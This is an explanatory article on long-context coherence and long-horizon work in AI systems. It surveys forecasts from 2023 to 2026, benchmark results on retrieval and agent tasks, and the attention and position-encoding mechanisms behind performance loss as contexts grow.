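# Can AI systems stay coherent over long contexts and work independently on long tasks?

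## What is meant by long-context coherence and long-horizon work?

Long-context coherence is the ability of an AI system to keep what it writes or does consistent with what came earlier, even when a great deal came earlier. Long-horizon work is work toward a single goal that takes many steps, where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. People tend to discuss the two together because the bigger jobs they want to give a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) usually need both. Examples include writing a novel and maintaining a large body of software.

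Suppose chapter 3 of a novel mentions that the heroine's brother died at sea when she was nine. If she refuses to board a ferry in chapter 20, readers will expect the refusal to have something to do with his death, and he can't appear at her wedding in chapter 31. By chapter 20, the death was mentioned tens of thousands of words ago, perhaps in half a sentence. Whoever writes the ferry scene has to realise that the death matters, without any cue in the scene itself.

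A codebase is the full set of source files behind a program. Suppose one file contains a function that looks up the price of a product, and a hundred other files rely on its interface, meaning what goes in and what comes out. If a programmer changes the output from dollars to cents, all hundred files need a matching change, and any that the programmer misses will show prices a hundred times too high. Automatic tests may catch that mistake, but nothing comparable catches the brother at the wedding.

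*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, defines coherence as actions that stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Because the picture can change, a novelist can decide in chapter 25 that the brother who died in chapter 3 survived, as long as she goes back and revises chapter 3. For text, the same idea means that later output has to agree with earlier facts and commitments and keep serving the goal.

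### What the model has in front of it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about three quarters of an English word. The context is all the tokens the model takes as input when it produces the next one, including instructions, documents and its own output so far. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts as context.

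Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to draw more on some earlier tokens in its context than on others. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from the first step of a task to the five-hundredth. Unlike a programmer, who learns a codebase by working on it for months, the model must therefore keep whatever it finds out about the job in its context or in a file it can read again.

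A model on its own only produces text, so developers run it in a loop to get work done. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program's tests. The surrounding software, called the harness, executes the command and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the result and writes the next command. A model in such a loop is an agent, and one turn of the loop is a step. The harness also supplies the tools, manages what stays in the context and handles crashes. Chen and colleagues report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. So a claim about what AI can or can't finish is usually about a particular combination of model and harness.

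### Long contexts, long memories and long tasks

Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that writers often conflate. Accepting a long context is a property of the model. Remembering across sessions, so that something mentioned on Monday is still available on Thursday, is a property of the whole system. A long horizon is a property of the task and refers to how many sequential decisions or actions the task takes to complete.

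Any one of these can occur without the others. A chatbot may accept a million tokens but start every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Another may remember for years that a user is vegetarian but never do a task longer than suggesting a recipe. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the least obvious combination, a long task in a short context. Over ten days, an agent reproduced a published machine learning result. The session in charge went through 47 context resets, and no weights changed. The agent kept track of the work by writing plans, decisions and findings to files and rereading them after each reset. It had some help from a person who checked in once a day, and it escalated about two dozen matters. This single run shows that an agent can complete a long task in a short context, but it provides little evidence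 of how often that would work.

A large amount of work does not by itself make a task long in this sense. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the nonprofit evaluator METR, tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need rather than the time the agent takes. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could take one each. It treats a search for needles in a haystack of ten million words the same way. Its prime example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

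It is less clear than it looks whether novels and codebases can be divided into independent parts. A well-designed codebase partly can, because interfaces let programmers work on separate files without knowing each other's code. A publisher could assign each chapter of a novel to a different writer, but all the writers would need to know the plot details that affect their chapters. Richard Ngo argued in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) that even projects as long as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can almost always be broken into parts that don't require understanding the whole, though he granted that this understanding often helps the humans doing them. If he is right, a lot of work that seems long is made up of much shorter tasks.

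### How much fits

At about three quarters of a word per token, a 100,000-word novel comes to about 130,000 tokens. In the March 2024 podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, host Dwarkesh Patel discussed models that accept a million tokens. Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, recalled that context windows of 100,000 tokens had surprised people when they came out less than a year earlier. The novel would not have fit in the older window, but it takes up only about an eighth of the newer one.

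A large codebase doesn't fit in the window. At about ten tokens a line, a million lines is ten million tokens, or ten times the window, so an agent can see at most a tenth of the code at once. That is often enough for a single change. If the hundred files that rely on the price function have 300 lines each, they come to 300,000 tokens and fit in the window, but the agent has to find them first.

Agents also fill the context window as they work. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (a command, its output and some reasoning), an agent fills a million-token window in 500 steps, which takes a little over four hours at half a minute per step. The harness then has to discard some of the text or replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction.

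Images fill the context window faster than text. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a million tokens of screenshots can record at most half an hour of computer work. Ten million would hold about six hours, and ten billion about eight months. With text and sound alone, around 40 million tokens might be enough for several months of work experience.

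### The claim that these limits hold AI back

From 2023 to 2025, a number of researchers and forecasters named one or both of these limits as a main obstacle to extended work by the models of the time. They mostly agreed on what the problem was, but hardly agreed on how long it would last.

Ngo's 2023 essay ranks AI systems by how much time human experts would need to beat them. A one-minute system outperforms experts who have one minute per task, on tasks such as answering questions about a short passage. A one-month system would outperform experts who have a month, on tasks such as writing a new operating system. Ngo called coherence over time "a major bottleneck" for language models because longer episodes take the model further from anything in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and more real time, which leaves less data to learn from. He thought it more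 likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would write publishable 50,000-word books and build all but the most complex apps. He expected the best humans to still be better at writing novels and at robustly pursuing a plan over several days.

*AI Timelines*, a written debate Habryka hosted in November of that year, called a version of this idea the horizon length hypothesis. It holds that the longer a task's feedback loops are, the harder it is for an AI to get good at the task. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave the hypothesis less weight than Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy did. He guessed that 100 million examples of tasks a million seconds long (about eleven and a half days), on top of 100 trillion short training examples, would probably be enough. His median estimate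 for when AI could take over 99% of remote jobs was 4 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. Horizon length accounts for only part of that spread, because Erdil's estimate owed a lot to a general distrust of arguments with dramatic conclusions.

By 2024, Patel understood many people to believe that agents had not taken off because models could not keep working on an assignment for hours or weeks. Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, disagreed. He thought the limiting factor had been "nines of reliability", not context. A model that gets a basic task right 90% of the time can't chain many of them together, he argued, but a modest improvement could change that rather suddenly. Patel asked whether failing at a chain of tasks was itself the difficulty with long horizons, and Douglas agreed that it was. This still leaves a disagreement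 about the remedy, because on Douglas's account a bigger context window does little for an agent that fails at one step in ten.

Two months later Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, said models could work coherently for five minutes. Schulman expected them to carry out whole coding projects within one or two years, largely because developers would start training them on long projects. Until then, most training data had covered single steps. He doubted that this would be enough to make them full colleagues, and suggested they might still lack taste and a feel for ambiguity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected more. In a June 2024 passage quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he wrote that if models could work on something for the equivalent of months, the result would be "an insane jump in capability."

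Erdil tied the two limits together most explicitly, in Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, from early 2025. He forecast large gains in programming and mathematics that year. But he wrote that "meaningful agency and coherence over long contexts" had improved only a little in two years and would probably still be out of reach after another two, in early 2027. His argument rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that the abilities evolution has spent longest optimising in animals are the hardest to reproduce in machines. Animals have been pursuing goals for far longer than humans have been doing algebra. As examples, he predicted that by the end of 2025 no AI would write from scratch a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) for a language about as complex as Rust, or develop an original video game that sold more than $100,000 worth of copies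 on Steam under ordinary conditions.

In March 2025, much the same observation led to opposite forecasts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often struggled more with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with the skills for any single step. METR also found that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that trend continued for two to four more years, AI would be able to complete a wide range of week-long tasks, and if it continued to the end of the decade, month-long projects. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, saw software agents break down once a codebase became complex enough, and judged them about as bad at staying on target as GPT-3.5-era models. He thought METR's tasks were too clean to reveal this. He expected the existing approach to produce useful tools by the 2030s,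 but not broadly capable agents.

In the comments on *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis and one of his critics agreed that staying on track over long stretches of work was the ability to watch, but disagreed about whether it was improving. Ruthenis granted that more training would let models stay on track for longer, but he expected each extension to require steeply more computation, and no model ever to learn a general method for continuing indefinitely. Another commenter argued that anyone who builds a new system or company accumulates a mass of interlocking facts about it, such as which parts of the software depend on which. None of that is on the internet, so a model can only have it in its context, and the commenter expected models to struggle more the more of it a task required, "now and forever." This prediction was specifically about long-context coherence, and the commenter would not have been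 very surprised to see agents manage some long tasks anyway.

That spring, Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked with Erdil at Epoch AI, told Patel that AI had gained one major ability about every three years, and that coherence over very long horizons might be among those it still lacked. He said he would change his mind substantially if an agent could finish a newly released video game with no guides to it in the training data. When Patel brought up Anthropic's Claude playing Pokémon, Erdil replied that the model got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, even though it could probably have told a stuck player how to get out. By contrast, Douglas told Patel in May that within about a year agents would do close to a junior software engineer's day of work.

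None of these people had a settled method for estimating a date from the symptom. When Erdil and Barnett compared views in *Disagreements on AGI timelines* in the spring of 2025, Erdil had lowered his estimate for an AI that could do any remote job from 40 years to 30. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave about 20 years.

The broader question of whether AI can do an employee's work was still open in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group published a test of six models on its own work tasks on November 17. None met its standard for an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. A model can fall short of an employee for many reasons, so the result alone doesn't show whether limits in long-context coherence or long-horizon work were responsible.

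## How much of a long context can current models use?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives the same figure for Gemini 4 Neon. The best models of 2026 can find a single passage almost anywhere in a million tokens. Models do much worse when they have to act on all of the text, though most of the evidence for this comes from models released in 2025 and from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

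### How the tests work

The easiest kind of long-context test is known as a needle in a haystack. For example, a tester gives a model a list of 1,000 café orders with one unrelated sentence added, such as "The cellar key is under the blue flowerpot", and asks where the cellar key is. The model can succeed by matching words, because the question repeats "cellar key" and nothing else in the list resembles it.

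A model can't find the answer by matching words if the planted sentence is "Tomas has coeliac disease" and the question is which customer should avoid ordinary bread. It has to connect the disease with bread. NoLiMa, a benchmark (a standard test) from early 2025, consists of questions like this, which share no distinctive words with the sentence that answers them. The ferry scene in the novel poses a similar problem because it doesn't mention a brother.

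MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is difficult because the model must tell similar items apart. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes the benchmark as a long artificial conversation in which the model must retrieve one specific instance of a repeated request. The harder version contains eight such instances, or "needles". The task is like recalling the note on a customer's fifth order of lemon tarts when she has ordered them eight times, each time with a different note to the baker.

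GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links in a network. The context is a long list of links between points, and the model has to name either all the points a certain number of links away from a starting point or all the points that link directly to a given one. If a café recorded who had recommended it to each customer, a comparable question would be which customers are three recommendations away from Ines. A model that misses one link also misses every point that can only be reached through it.

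The most demanding tests require the model to process every item, for example by adding a 10% service charge to all 1,000 orders and writing out the new list. A perfect score on a needle test, which requires finding only one item, is weak evidence that a model can do this. Suppose a model handles each line correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will find a single item 999 times in 1,000, which rounds to a perfect score, but its chance of rewriting the whole list without a mistake is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. At 99% per line, which would still look good for retrieval, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. This calculation assumes independent errors, so it leaves out the risk that the model skips line 400 and then puts every later charge next to the wrong order.

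### What went wrong from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that models of the time answered questions best when the relevant document was near the beginning or end of the context, and worse when it was in the middle. The next year, a team at NVIDIA published RULER, a benchmark that includes finding several facts hidden in a long text, tracing chains of variables and counting words. Many models' performance dropped well before the context length their makers advertised. On NoLiMa, another long-context benchmark, most of the models tested scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did on short contexts, though all of them accepted at least 128,000 tokens.

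Results like these led researchers to talk about a model's effective context length, the length up to which it keeps a stated fraction of its short-context score. This length depends on the task and the fraction chosen.

Some models were doing better on stories by mid-2025. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model*, published by The Decoder, reported on a Fiction.Live test of how well models follow intricate plots. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90% up to 192,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. OpenAI's o3 performed similarly up to 128,000 tokens but dropped sharply at 192,000, close to its limit of 200,000.

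Most of these findings don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because a longer text usually contains more facts to combine and more passages that look like the answer but aren't. *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report on 18 models by the database company Chroma, tried to isolate the effect of length through experiments in which only the length changed. One experiment padded a needle test with irrelevant text, and another had models copy out a single word repeated many times. Performance fell with length in every experiment. The report's title has become the usual name for this decline in performance as the context grows, even when the task stays the same.

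Models also did slightly better when the surrounding text was shuffled. The author had expected the opposite, because a stray fact should stand out more against a logical argument. When uncertain, Claude models were the most likely to decline to answer and GPT models the least likely. The author cautions that the results describe the models of July 2025 and that more training may well make performance more consistent.

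### Retrieval scores in 2026

Current models can largely retrieve information from across a long context. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) reports an increase from 18.5% to 76% between two Claude models on the MRCR retrieval test with eight needles and a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 96.3% on contexts between 512,000 and a million tokens.

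On Google's own version of MRCR, which also uses eight needles, gains at one length don't always carry over to a longer one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro at 128,000 tokens, but both scored 26.3% at a million. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reported 54.0% at a million tokens. By August, the next model had reached 97.0% at 128,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

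The table compares GraphWalks results published by Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's scores are for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier relative of Fable 5.2, and come from Agentpedia. Google's figure for Neon comes from NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

| Model | Test | Shorter context | Longest context | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MRCR | – | 18.5% at 1M | Buntz |
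| Gemini 3 Pro | MRCR (Google) | 77% at 128K | 26.3% at 1M | Buntz |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR | – | 76% at 1M | Buntz |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MRCR (Google) | 84.9% at 128K | 26.3% at 1M | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MRCR (Google) | 91.8% at 128K | 54.0% at 1M | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR | 91.5% at 256K–512K | 73.8% at 512K–1M | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR | 100% at 256K–512K | 96.3% at 512K–1M | OpenAI |
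| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, several links | 91.1 at 256K | 79.4 at 1M | Agentpedia |
| Gemini 4 Neon | GraphWalks | – | 95.2% across 256K–1M | NDTV Profit |

These numbers aren't a fair way to rank the companies, because Google's MRCR is a different test from OpenAI's, and OpenAI reports the best result from any level of reasoning effort. But the trend within each company is clear. A model that scores 96% to 100% on MRCR can't be missing much in the middle of its context, so the failure that *Lost in the Middle* described is probably almost gone in the best models, at least for this kind of lookup. MRCR questions identify the request the model has to find, so the scores are weaker evidence about lookups like NoLiMa's, where the model has to work out which passage matters.

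Following links over several steps is still harder than finding direct links. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 97.5 when it had to name the points that link directly to a given one, but 79.4 when it had to follow links outward over several steps. (F1 penalizes both missed points and wrong ones.) Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.3 and 68.1 on the same tasks, so this is improving too. Neon's 95.2% is a single figure for GraphWalks, and the easier task may have raised it a lot.

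### Processing every item

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) argues that retrieval tests miss an important kind of failure. Its example is an agent reconciling a 20,000-line invoice export, which has to find the right terms for each line, compute an adjustment and update the matching entry. RULER, which Ginsburg also worked on, requires answers that are short compared with the input, while the paper's new benchmark, Long-Transduction, requires an output about as long as the input. At the 128K setting, a model has to read about 65,000 tokens and write about 61,000 for each document.

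The individual operations are simple, such as calculating 2+4-1, sorting a short list of random identifiers, replacing codes with words from a dictionary, or transforming a table, for instance by reordering its rows and columns. The team varied the length and format of the input and the difficulty of each record (one line or table cell). They gave each model 240 documents at each of six lengths and measured the share of records it got exactly right.

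Accuracy fell with every increase in length for every model whose output hadn't already degenerated. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best throughout, but dropped from 90.9% at 4,000 tokens to 55.4% at 128,000. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models fell from 88.3% to 44.1%, and Falcon-H1 from 71.9% to 3.6%. The average relative loss across models was 62.8%. Since one wrong record can mean redoing or rechecking a whole ledger, Willette and colleagues also counted error-free documents. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek produced 41 out of 240, the two Qwen models 11 and 2, and the other four none.

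These losses depend on the task as well as the length. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek got 96.1% of the sums right but only 26.2% of the table items. Removing line numbers cut average accuracy at that length by about two thirds on both sorting and dictionary lookup, compared with 16% on arithmetic. Without line numbers, a model has to keep track of its place from the surrounding text.

In the sorting task without line numbers, models often wrote a correctly sorted list that didn't match the expected answer. The paper's explanation is that models can identify the operation but fail to read the right problem from the context. The scoring may account for some of these mismatches. Without line numbers, the scorer matches answers to inputs by position, so a model that skips one line and sorts the rest correctly gets no credit for anything after the skip. Skipping a line would be a real error in a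 ledger, but a much smaller one than misreading hundreds of lines.

All eight models in the study were open-weight, and one couldn't go past 32,000 tokens. The team turned off reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before answering. They left out closed models because in pilot runs these often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Users can't turn off reasoning in Fable 5.2, so the experiment can't be repeated on it under the same conditions. Models with reasoning might do considerably better. An agent with tools would write a short program to do the sums and the sorting, and would probably get all of them right. The result is more relevant to work that no short program can do, such as judging 5,000 customer complaints one by one.

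Output limits also matter for work like that. According to TecAdmin, Fable 5.2 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response. NDTV Profit gives a limit of 64,000 for a standard response from Neon, which can write longer ones in a slower background mode. Fable 5.2 can read a million tokens at once, but it would need at least eight responses to write a revision of the same length.

### When the agent has to collect the context itself

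In all the tests so far, the model receives its text in one piece, but an agent has to collect most of its text with tools. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures what happens as the amount of material to explore grows while the instructions stay the same. In one of its 15 tasks, an agent gathers the dates of a student's final exams from a course website and an email inbox and enters them in a spreadsheet. The testers can add courses, announcements and irrelevant emails until the agent would need to read 256,000 tokens of tool results instead of 8,000.

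Each model did 75 runs at each of seven sizes. A script checked the final state of the spreadsheet or database and gave no partial credit. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded. The last two columns show each model's effective context length based on these scores, using thresholds of 85% and 50% of its score at the 8K setting.

| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K | Keeps 85% up to | Keeps half up to |
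|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 32K | 64K |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 16K | 128K |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16K | 96K |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 16K | 64K |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 16K | 32K |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 42.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 16K | 32K |
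| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 8K | 32K |

Claude has the longest effective length by the 85% standard and GPT-5.2 by the 50% standard, so which model handles long contexts better can depend on the threshold. With 75 runs per size, each score is uncertain by several points, and GPT-5.2 missed the 85% mark at 32K by about one point. But every model's effective length is well below its window by the 85% standard, and Gemini 3 Flash fell below that mark before the material filled 4% of its window.

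The open-weight models did about as well as GPT-5.2 at short context lengths, and three of them beat it at 8K. At 128K, GPT-5.2 succeeded about twice as often as the best open-weight model, a difference that tests on short tasks would not have shown.

Some of the decline for Claude and DeepSeek comes from exceeding the context window rather than from context rot. When a run exceeded the window, the harness cut off the oldest text and the agent had to look things up again. Claude's runs at the 128K setting averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window. Gemini 3 Flash's window was more than large enough for its runs, but its score still fell by two thirds between 8K and 128K.

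Agents also didn't read enough. Beyond 96K, the number of tool calls mostly stopped rising even though the material kept growing, and some agents gave up a search after the first page of results. Gemini 3 Flash's runs at 128K totaled about 101,000 tokens, less than the material it was supposed to read. Longer contexts may also require more work. The instructions stay the same, but a student with more courses may have more exams to enter, which gives the agent more chances to make an error that fails the whole run.

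Other failures look more like misuse of text already in the context. One agent retrieved a machine's vibration reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another ignored an explicit instruction not to change a file's column names. Zeng and colleagues say such failures were rare in short contexts. Better context management recovered part of the loss at 128K, but no method they tried at that length got any model to 50%.

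The newest models tested in LOCA-bench date from December 2025. Models of that generation scored between 18.5% and 26.3% on MRCR at a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3% on OpenAI's version of MRCR, so the models of late 2026 would very likely do better on LOCA-bench too. It is hard to guess from retrieval scores how much better they would do. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% on Google's version of MRCR at 128,000 tokens, but the smaller Gemini 3 Flash completed only about one in five LOCA-bench tasks at the same nominal length.

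## Why do models use information less well as the context grows?

In a long context, the relevant tokens compete with more irrelevant ones, and they are often at distances the model rarely saw in training. Experiments that change one factor at a time have shown that irrelevant tokens and distance can each reduce accuracy, though nearly all of them used small open-weight models. The effect of training data is harder to isolate. The cost of processing long texts matters mainly because it leads developers to build models that read them less thoroughly.

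### How attention works

A transformer has dozens of layers, each with multiple attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of earlier information would help at this point, the key encodes what kind of information the token holds, and the value is the information itself. While a model writes the ferry scene, a head might compute a query that matches the keys of the words about the brother's death in chapter 3.

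For a query q and n tokens with keys k and values v, the head computes

$$z_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{z_l}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j v_j$$

The first formula gives token j a score. The head multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in token j's key, adds up the results, and divides by the square root of d, the length of the lists. The second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into weights that are all positive and sum to one. The output o is the weighted average of the values, so a token with a weight of 0.7 dominates the output and one with a weight of 0.02 hardly affects it.

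### Dilution

Because the weights sum to one, every extra token takes some weight from the others, even if it is irrelevant. Suppose one token matters, and its score is D higher than the scores of the other n − 1 tokens, which all tie. Its weight is then

$$\frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}$$

With D = 10, the weight is about 0.69 in a context of 10,000 tokens and 0.02 in a context of a million. The token's score is still higher than every other token's by the same amount, but there are a hundred times as many other tokens. For the weight to stay at one half, D must equal ln(n − 1), which is 9.2 at 10,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. The increase is modest, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that ordinary training may not produce it when the relevant facts are scattered thinly through filler.

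The example is much simpler than a real model, which has many heads. Only one of them needs to attend strongly to the token for later layers to use it. Training can also widen the gaps between scores, and the formula allows a lead of 14.

Irrelevant tokens also don't all score the same. Most score far below the relevant token, and those that score close to it account for most of the attention weight it loses. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if m tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, its weight is at most 1/(1 + me^−Δ). If 100 tokens score only 2 points lower, that limit is about 7%. If a million tokens score 14 points lower, the relevant token still gets 55%. So text that resembles the answer should do much more harm than unrelated text.

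Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, to read a collection of documents and output the code of the document that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on 500 to 10,000, with the largest tests reaching about a million tokens. Many of the wrong documents were chosen because they resembled a right one.

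On web search queries, the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. In the layer where the model starts to settle on an answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%, while the output as a whole shrank by only about a third. Later layers therefore still received a fairly strong signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

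The team then tried two remedies. One multiplied the scores by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, much as the calculation above suggests. The other discarded all but the 256 most promising documents partway through the network. Each remedy alone raised accuracy with 10,000 documents to between 16% and 19%, and using both raised it to about 20%.

Even after this recovery, the small model did no worse on the web queries than a conventional search model. The search model scores each document separately, so the documents can't dilute each other, but it still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as lookalikes accumulated. On a set of encyclopaedia questions, it fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%. The small model fell from 97.0% to 0.5% on the same questions, and discarding documents brought it back to 78.5%. Dilution thus explains nearly all of the small model's decline on the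 encyclopaedia questions, but only part of its decline on the web queries.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the web queries. That is close to the search model's result, so the lookalikes may have caused most of Gemini's drop. The experiment doesn't show how much dilution affects large models.

Bansal and colleagues changed attention in a different way. They planted a one-line bug in a real codebase and showed Qwen3 models between 5 and 10,000 lines of the code around it. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding code grew. They then adjusted only the weights that produce the queries, using a few dozen small training updates on the text at hand. In their controlled tests, this preserved much of the attention on the relevant tokens and raised accuracy. On a separate benchmark of questions about code repositories, it raised the largest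 of the three models' score from 30% to 52%, compared with 44% when the same computation was spent on reasoning. The updates train the model to predict the text in front of it, so they may also help in ways unrelated to attention.

In the planted-bug test, reasoning helped with short contexts but hardly at all with long ones. Bansal and colleagues explain this with a proof that the share of the relevant passage's signal a reasoning token carries is at most the token's attention weight on that passage. Reasoning can still help if one of its tokens gives the passage substantial weight, which seems to happen in larger models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that reasoning raised its larger V4 model's score on MRCR, the retrieval test with near-identical requests, from 44.7% to 83.5% at a million tokens.

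### Losses without any distraction

Models lose accuracy even when nothing competes for their attention, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler between the facts at the start and the question at the end. The problems covered school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, coding, and adding up three variables from a list of 50.

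To check retrieval, the team separately asked each model to recite the facts and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct. When filler extended the multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000 perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy at answering them still dropped by 24.2%.

The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model. The team replaced them with blank space, and at 30,000 tokens Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task. Scores still fell by up to 20 points when the blank space came first and the facts were right next to the question.

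Finally, the team masked the filler so that attention skipped it. The models then attended to the same tokens as in the short version, and only the distance between the facts and the question differed. The table shows accuracy in percent with no gap and with a masked gap of 30,000 tokens.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30K gap | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30K gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
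| School maths | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Coding | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Some of the loss with masking may arise because a masked gap is an unusual input. On coding, Llama lost 50 points with masking but 19.4 with blank space. Larger models were much less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on coding and nothing on adding variables, while Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths. The experiment shows that length alone can hurt performance, but the models it used were already old by 2026.

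Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They had the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation alone, without the long text. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### How models keep track of position

The attention formula does not account for token order. Shuffling the tokens would not change the score each query gives each key. Models therefore need a separate way to encode position, and most recent open-weight models use rotary position embedding (RoPE).

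RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a dial. It turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between their angles affects the score, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. At distance m it is

$$S(m) = \sum_n A_n \cos(m\omega_n + \varphi_n)$$

Here ωₙ is the speed at which pair n turns, and Aₙ and φₙ depend on the content of the two tokens. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, calculate that with typical Llama 3 settings, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. The fast pairs let a head distinguish neighbouring positions. The slow pairs barely turn, so the head can use them to detect a match in content at almost any distance.

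Using distances between tokens helps a model apply what it has learned to longer texts. In a toy task in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), accuracy with RoPE fell from 100% to 83% as sequences grew from 12 to 48 tokens, past the range used in training. With a separate code for each absolute position, accuracy fell to about 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

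The slow pairs cause trouble when the text is much longer than the training texts. A pair that never got past a quarter turn during training has only produced cosines between 0 and 1. On a longer text the cosine becomes negative, which the model has not learned to interpret. *Beyond Real* (2025) identifies these negative values as a reason for poor performance beyond the trained length, and *Jet-Long* (2026) describes the resulting attention scores as erratic.

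The simplest fix is position interpolation, which squeezes the positions of a long text into the range the model saw in training. If a model trained on 8,000 tokens has to read 32,000, the software divides every position by four. No angle is new to the model, but neighbouring tokens are only a quarter of a step apart, so their order is harder to make out. Later methods such as YaRN and LongRoPE change the speeds of different pairs by different amounts. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) points out that many such methods rely on hand-made rules and the right settings can vary with the model and the target length.

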